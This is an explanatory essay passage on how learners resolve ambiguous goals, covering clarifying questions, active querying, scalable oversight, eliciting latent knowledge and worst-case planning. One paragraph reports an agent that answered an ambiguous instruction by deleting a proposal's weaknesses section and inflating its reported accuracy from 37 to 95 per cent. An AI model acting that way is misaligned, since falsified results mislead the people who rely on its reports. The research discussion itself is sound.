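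More recent experiments have used robots. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup's distance from a laptop varies between her demonstrations, either because she doesn't care about the laptop or because she wasn't paying attention to it. When a feature varies widely, the robot treats it as a possible gap in what it was taught, names it and asks for more demonstrations.

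Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When it told them which feature it was unsure about, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without this explanation lowered it slightly. The robot always named the right feature in this part of the study, so the result shows that naming the right feature helps people teach, but doesn't measure how reliably a robot would identify it.

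In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot made the task easier by offering two movements and asking which was better. It chose pairs that differed in the uncertain feature and told people to focus on that feature. In simulations with few questions, its improved starting assumptions improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over the standard method.

Both methods start from a list of features that might matter. A robot with no feature for rugs can't ask about rugs. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on part of this problem. A robot can check how well the features it knows explain a person's corrections, and a person can teach it a new feature by moving its arm from places where that feature is strong to places where it is weak. The owner could start with the arm above the rug and move it away. This works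 only if she realizes what is missing and the robot's sensors can detect rugs.

AI systems that could ask for clarification often don't. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that received an ambiguous instruction to make sure a proposal was accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37 to 95 per cent.

### One well-chosen question

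These repairs all rely on cases someone chose, such as sets of pictures, chess puzzles or features on a list, but the original argument is about a plan the learner finds later.

A learner that can search for plans can also use that ability to find informative questions. Suppose a household robot has two candidates for what its owner means by "clean": an even surface and a surface free of crumbs. Both count a wiped table as clean and a table with visible crumbs as dirty, and they disagree on only 1 plan in 1,000. If the robot asked about plans at random, it would need 1,000 questions on average to reach one that distinguished the candidates. Instead, it can check plans against both candidates until it finds one on which they disagree, such as covering the crumbs with a cloth. It can then ask, "If there are crumbs under this cloth, is the table clean?"

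The owner says no. That one answer rules out the even surface, along with everything that candidate implied about newspapers, paint and new tabletops, which neither of them has mentioned. The deciding case needn't be extreme. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) discusses learners that ask only about cases on which the surviving candidates disagree. The robot could apply the same rule to its plans, asking the owner before it carries out any plan on which its surviving candidates disagree. If the owner's concept is on the list and she always answers correctly, the robot can never mistake a dirty table for a clean one, because any verdict shared by all the candidates is also hers, and she decides the other cases herself.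 This holds however long the robot searches, so under these two conditions the method overcomes the problem of unchosen cases.

The number of questions the robot needs depends on how the candidates differ. Ten well-chosen questions may be enough for 1,000 candidates, as with the list of natural concepts. But if each wrong candidate makes an exception for a different covering, such as cloth, newspaper or paint, each question rules out only one, and the robot could need 999. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) finds a similar gap between the best and worst cases when a learner has to identify the right mapping between concepts.

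Having the right concept on the list is a much stronger condition. Suppose the robot discovers a fast cleaning fluid that leaves an invisible, poisonous film. The surface is even and free of crumbs, so the table is clean under both candidate concepts and the robot has no reason to ask. If 1 plan in 100,000 has a fault like this and such plans score highest, a search through 1,000 plans will choose a faulty one about 1 per cent of the time, and a search through 100,000 about 63 per cent of the time. Before the robot asked about the cloth, a search through only 1,000 plans carried that 63 per cent risk. The question therefore greatly reduced the risk for a search of a given size, but did not eliminate it.

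Adding more candidates would help. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that builds imaginary cases by combining feature values at random and measures uncertainty by how much the surviving reward functions disagree. A robot using it could consider an even surface with crumbs before encountering one. But these combinations also come from a list of features, so none of them would include a film if the list had no feature for it.

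### When the teacher cannot judge the case

A well-chosen question can do harm if the teacher answers it wrongly. Suppose the robot shows its owner only a photograph of the cloth. She doesn't know about the crumbs and says the table is clean. If the robot initially considered its two candidates equally likely and assumes she is right nine times in ten, her answer raises its confidence in the wrong one from 50 to 90 per cent.

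A robot that knew what she could see would expect her to say "clean" whichever concept she had, so it would stay at 50 per cent. Lang and Forré's method makes this kind of correction, but they note that ambiguity can remain when a person sees or understands only part of what happens. To resolve it, the robot would have to tell her about the crumbs. Getting the robot to report honestly what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

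Sometimes an AI can replace a hard question with an easy one. The AI that guards a diamond may have to decide whether its goal is to keep the diamond in the vault or to keep a diamond on the camera. When it searches for a case where these goals differ, it might find one involving a device that nobody understands. It could instead ask about a thief who takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. Anyone can answer that, and the answer also settles the case of the strange device. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a similar way to choose questions about computer programs, favoring those that rule out many candidates and are easy to understand.

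The substitution fails if the candidate goals differ only on hard cases. Suppose the wrong goal is that no human expert would find any sign of theft. This goal matches the right one on the taped photograph and on every other trick that people could recognize. The two differ only on tricks that people couldn't understand, and nobody could judge an example of one without trusting the AI's description.

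Advisers might help a person judge a case that is too hard for her alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies a judge who must choose between two advisers after they discuss a question. It considers only questions on which the advisers disagree and at least one is right. This restriction is much like assuming that the right concept is on the robot's list, and two advisers with the same blind spot would not meet it.

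In other cases, such as diamonds made of carbon-14, the teacher may know all the facts and still have no settled view. The learner can ask her to decide, but her answer may depend on how the question is worded.

When no reliable answer is available, the learner can look for a plan that does well on every candidate, but its choice depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose wiping the table scores 4 on both of the robot's candidates, while covering it with a cloth, which is quicker, scores 10 on "even surface" and 0 on "free of crumbs". The cloth has the higher average, 5 against 4, so a robot that used the average, as one version of the CoinRun agent did, would cover the crumbs. If it judged each plan by its lowest score instead, it would wipe them up.

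That kind of caution works well for a table because wiping it satisfies every candidate. It is less useful in the vault, where every plan that might stop a clever thief may be bad under at least one surviving candidate. The AI would then do nothing and let the thief take the diamond.
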